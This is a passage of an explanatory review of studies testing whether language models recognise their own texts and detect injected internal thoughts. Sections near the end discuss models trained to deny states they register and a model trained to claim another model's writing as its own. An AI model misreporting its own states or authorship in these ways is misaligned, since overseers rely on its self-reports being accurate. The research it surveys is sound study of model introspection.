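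A model must know its own name to identify itself as a text's author. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" could not be a real model because OpenAI had not released it yet. A model that reasons this way could recognise its own style and still choose the wrong name.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to answer yes or no to whether it had written a text. Average accuracy was 82 per cent for short texts and 72 per cent for long ones, worse than the 90 per cent a model would get by always answering "no". GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never answered "yes". Telling the models which ten systems had written the texts barely helped.

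But a model that recognises its own writing only weakly should answer "no" in this yes-or-no test. Suppose all ten models wrote equally many texts, and one text looks three times as likely to come from the model being tested as from any of the others. The chance that the model wrote it is still only 25 per cent (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9)). The test can therefore miss weak recognition altogether.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) changed this in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and computer code. In one version, the model saw two answers to the same request and had to pick "your original output". In the other, it saw a single answer and was told that half of the answers were its own. The text in the example above would then have a 75 per cent chance of being the model's own, and "yes" would be the right answer.

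Models often answered correctly when choosing between two texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80 per cent of the time or more on all four kinds of text. When given a single text, most models were right close to 50 per cent of the time, which is chance.

Part of the success has nothing to do with recognition. Models tended to claim whichever answer they thought was better, so strong models did well against weak ones, and models often did worse than chance against stronger ones. St. Amand and colleagues therefore estimated how each model would do against another that users rated equally highly:

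| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Average of 23 model set-ups | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears able to recognise its own writing when tested on pairs of texts, but not when tested on single texts. Pairs may help because they give the model more text and let it compare styles. They also make the preference for better writing more likely to affect the result, and equal ratings from users do not guarantee that two particular answers are equally good.

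Text length is another possible clue, and St. Amand and colleagues did not control for it. *Style, Not Self* reports that in an earlier experiment, a small Llama model largely lost its ability to tell its own texts from those of other models when all the texts were the same length.

A model could get a perfect score without remembering that it wrote the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a similar test, which it describes as attributing authorship without memory. The model sees the text in a new conversation and can judge only by its style, whereas a child at a mirror can also feel herself move and see the reflection move with her. Two models trained on much the same material may write so similarly that their style does not distinguish them.

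### Signs of recognition without a question

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) looks for self-recognition in how a model processes text. It measures entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Entropy is low when one word has nearly all the probability. Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The difference was close to zero in the smallest models and grew with model size.

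Like the eye-tracking test in Copenhagen, this test does not depend on the subject's willingness to answer. But a model's own text is also the text it predicts most easily, and the experiments suggest that predictable words themselves make its next predictions more certain. A model could therefore make more certain predictions on its own text without recognising that it wrote it.

The same researchers also asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether they had written the opening of its answer to a question, and it was often right. To find out how it did this, they altered its stored information about the question so that it no longer matched the answer. The model then began to deny writing openings that it had written. The part of the change related to surprise did not affect its replies. These replies evidently depend on a different process from the one that lowers entropy, so a model could fail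 one test and pass the other.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models who had written a text and compared the models' answers with their internal signs. They put the same text into a conversation as a message from the assistant (the model's own role), the user or the system. The models had not composed the text, so this tests whether a model keeps track of its role, not whether it recognizes its own style.

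In 13 models, the internal activity distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Only seven of those 13 identified it as their own when asked, and none of the other 12 models did. When the researchers edited out this internal distinction in six of the seven, those models stopped identifying the message as their own.

The six models that had an internal mark but gave no correct answer may be false negatives. However, an internal mark does not amount to recognition. Li and colleagues point out that a cricket's nervous system distinguishes its own chirps from other sounds, yet nobody concludes that a cricket would recognise itself in a mirror.

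A small change in formatting can also affect the ability itself. The model Qwen3.8-27B normally receives its earlier messages with an empty space for reasoning before each one. Without that space, the probability that it claimed its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Most of the internal mark also disappeared, so the change affected more than the model's answers. When the model could reason before answering, it claimed 63 per cent of its messages even without the space.

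### Training in how to talk about oneself

Companies train assistants in what to say about themselves, and this might make a model deny something it can detect. Bai and colleagues concede that companies may have trained their models to suppress self-recognition. In their study, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on one text, reasoning that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". But a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of why it answered as it did, and caution about an uncertain claim is sensible with or without such training.

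The best evidence comes from another kind of test, reported in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Researchers added a pattern of activity for a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal processing and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma3-27B's detection rate was 10.8 per cent, with no false alarms. When the researchers then removed the pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent.

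Detections rose more than false alarms, so the change did more than make the model readier to say "yes". The model must have been registering many injections that it had previously denied. Training other copies to affirm that they had thoughts and internal states also increased correct detection, which makes it more likely that learned denial partly caused the earlier misses.

This partly resembles the compliance account, since training keeps the model from showing an ability it has. But before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one, so later training seems to have produced the ability as well as hidden it. Also, children on the compliance account hold back because they are unsure what adults allow, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model considers what anyone allows.

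Making a model more likely to report a detection does not always help. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a model that also processes images. Pushing the model towards "yes" restored correct reports with one wording of the question. With another wording, the model reported more detections but still could not identify the concept. In the pass-rate formula, the push raised *s* in the first case and probably only *f* in the second.

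The same problem arises when researchers train models to recognise their own writing. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models this way, and their improvement carried over to other versions of the test. But they could also train a model to claim another model's writing as its own, and this carried over too. Such a model has learned which style to label as its own, much as Skinner's pigeons learned to peck at a dot.

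It is still unclear whether learned denial explains failures with text, because the evidence that removing the refusal pattern helps comes from a different task. One could repeat the yes-or-no test on an open model with and without that pattern. If denial had been hiding recognition, removing the pattern should make the model claim its own texts much more often than other models' texts.

Asking a model which of two texts it wrote partly controls for reluctance to claim authorship, since the model has to claim one of them. Reluctance is therefore a poor explanation for DeepSeek 3.1's result, which was only 51.5 per cent correct against an equally rated model.
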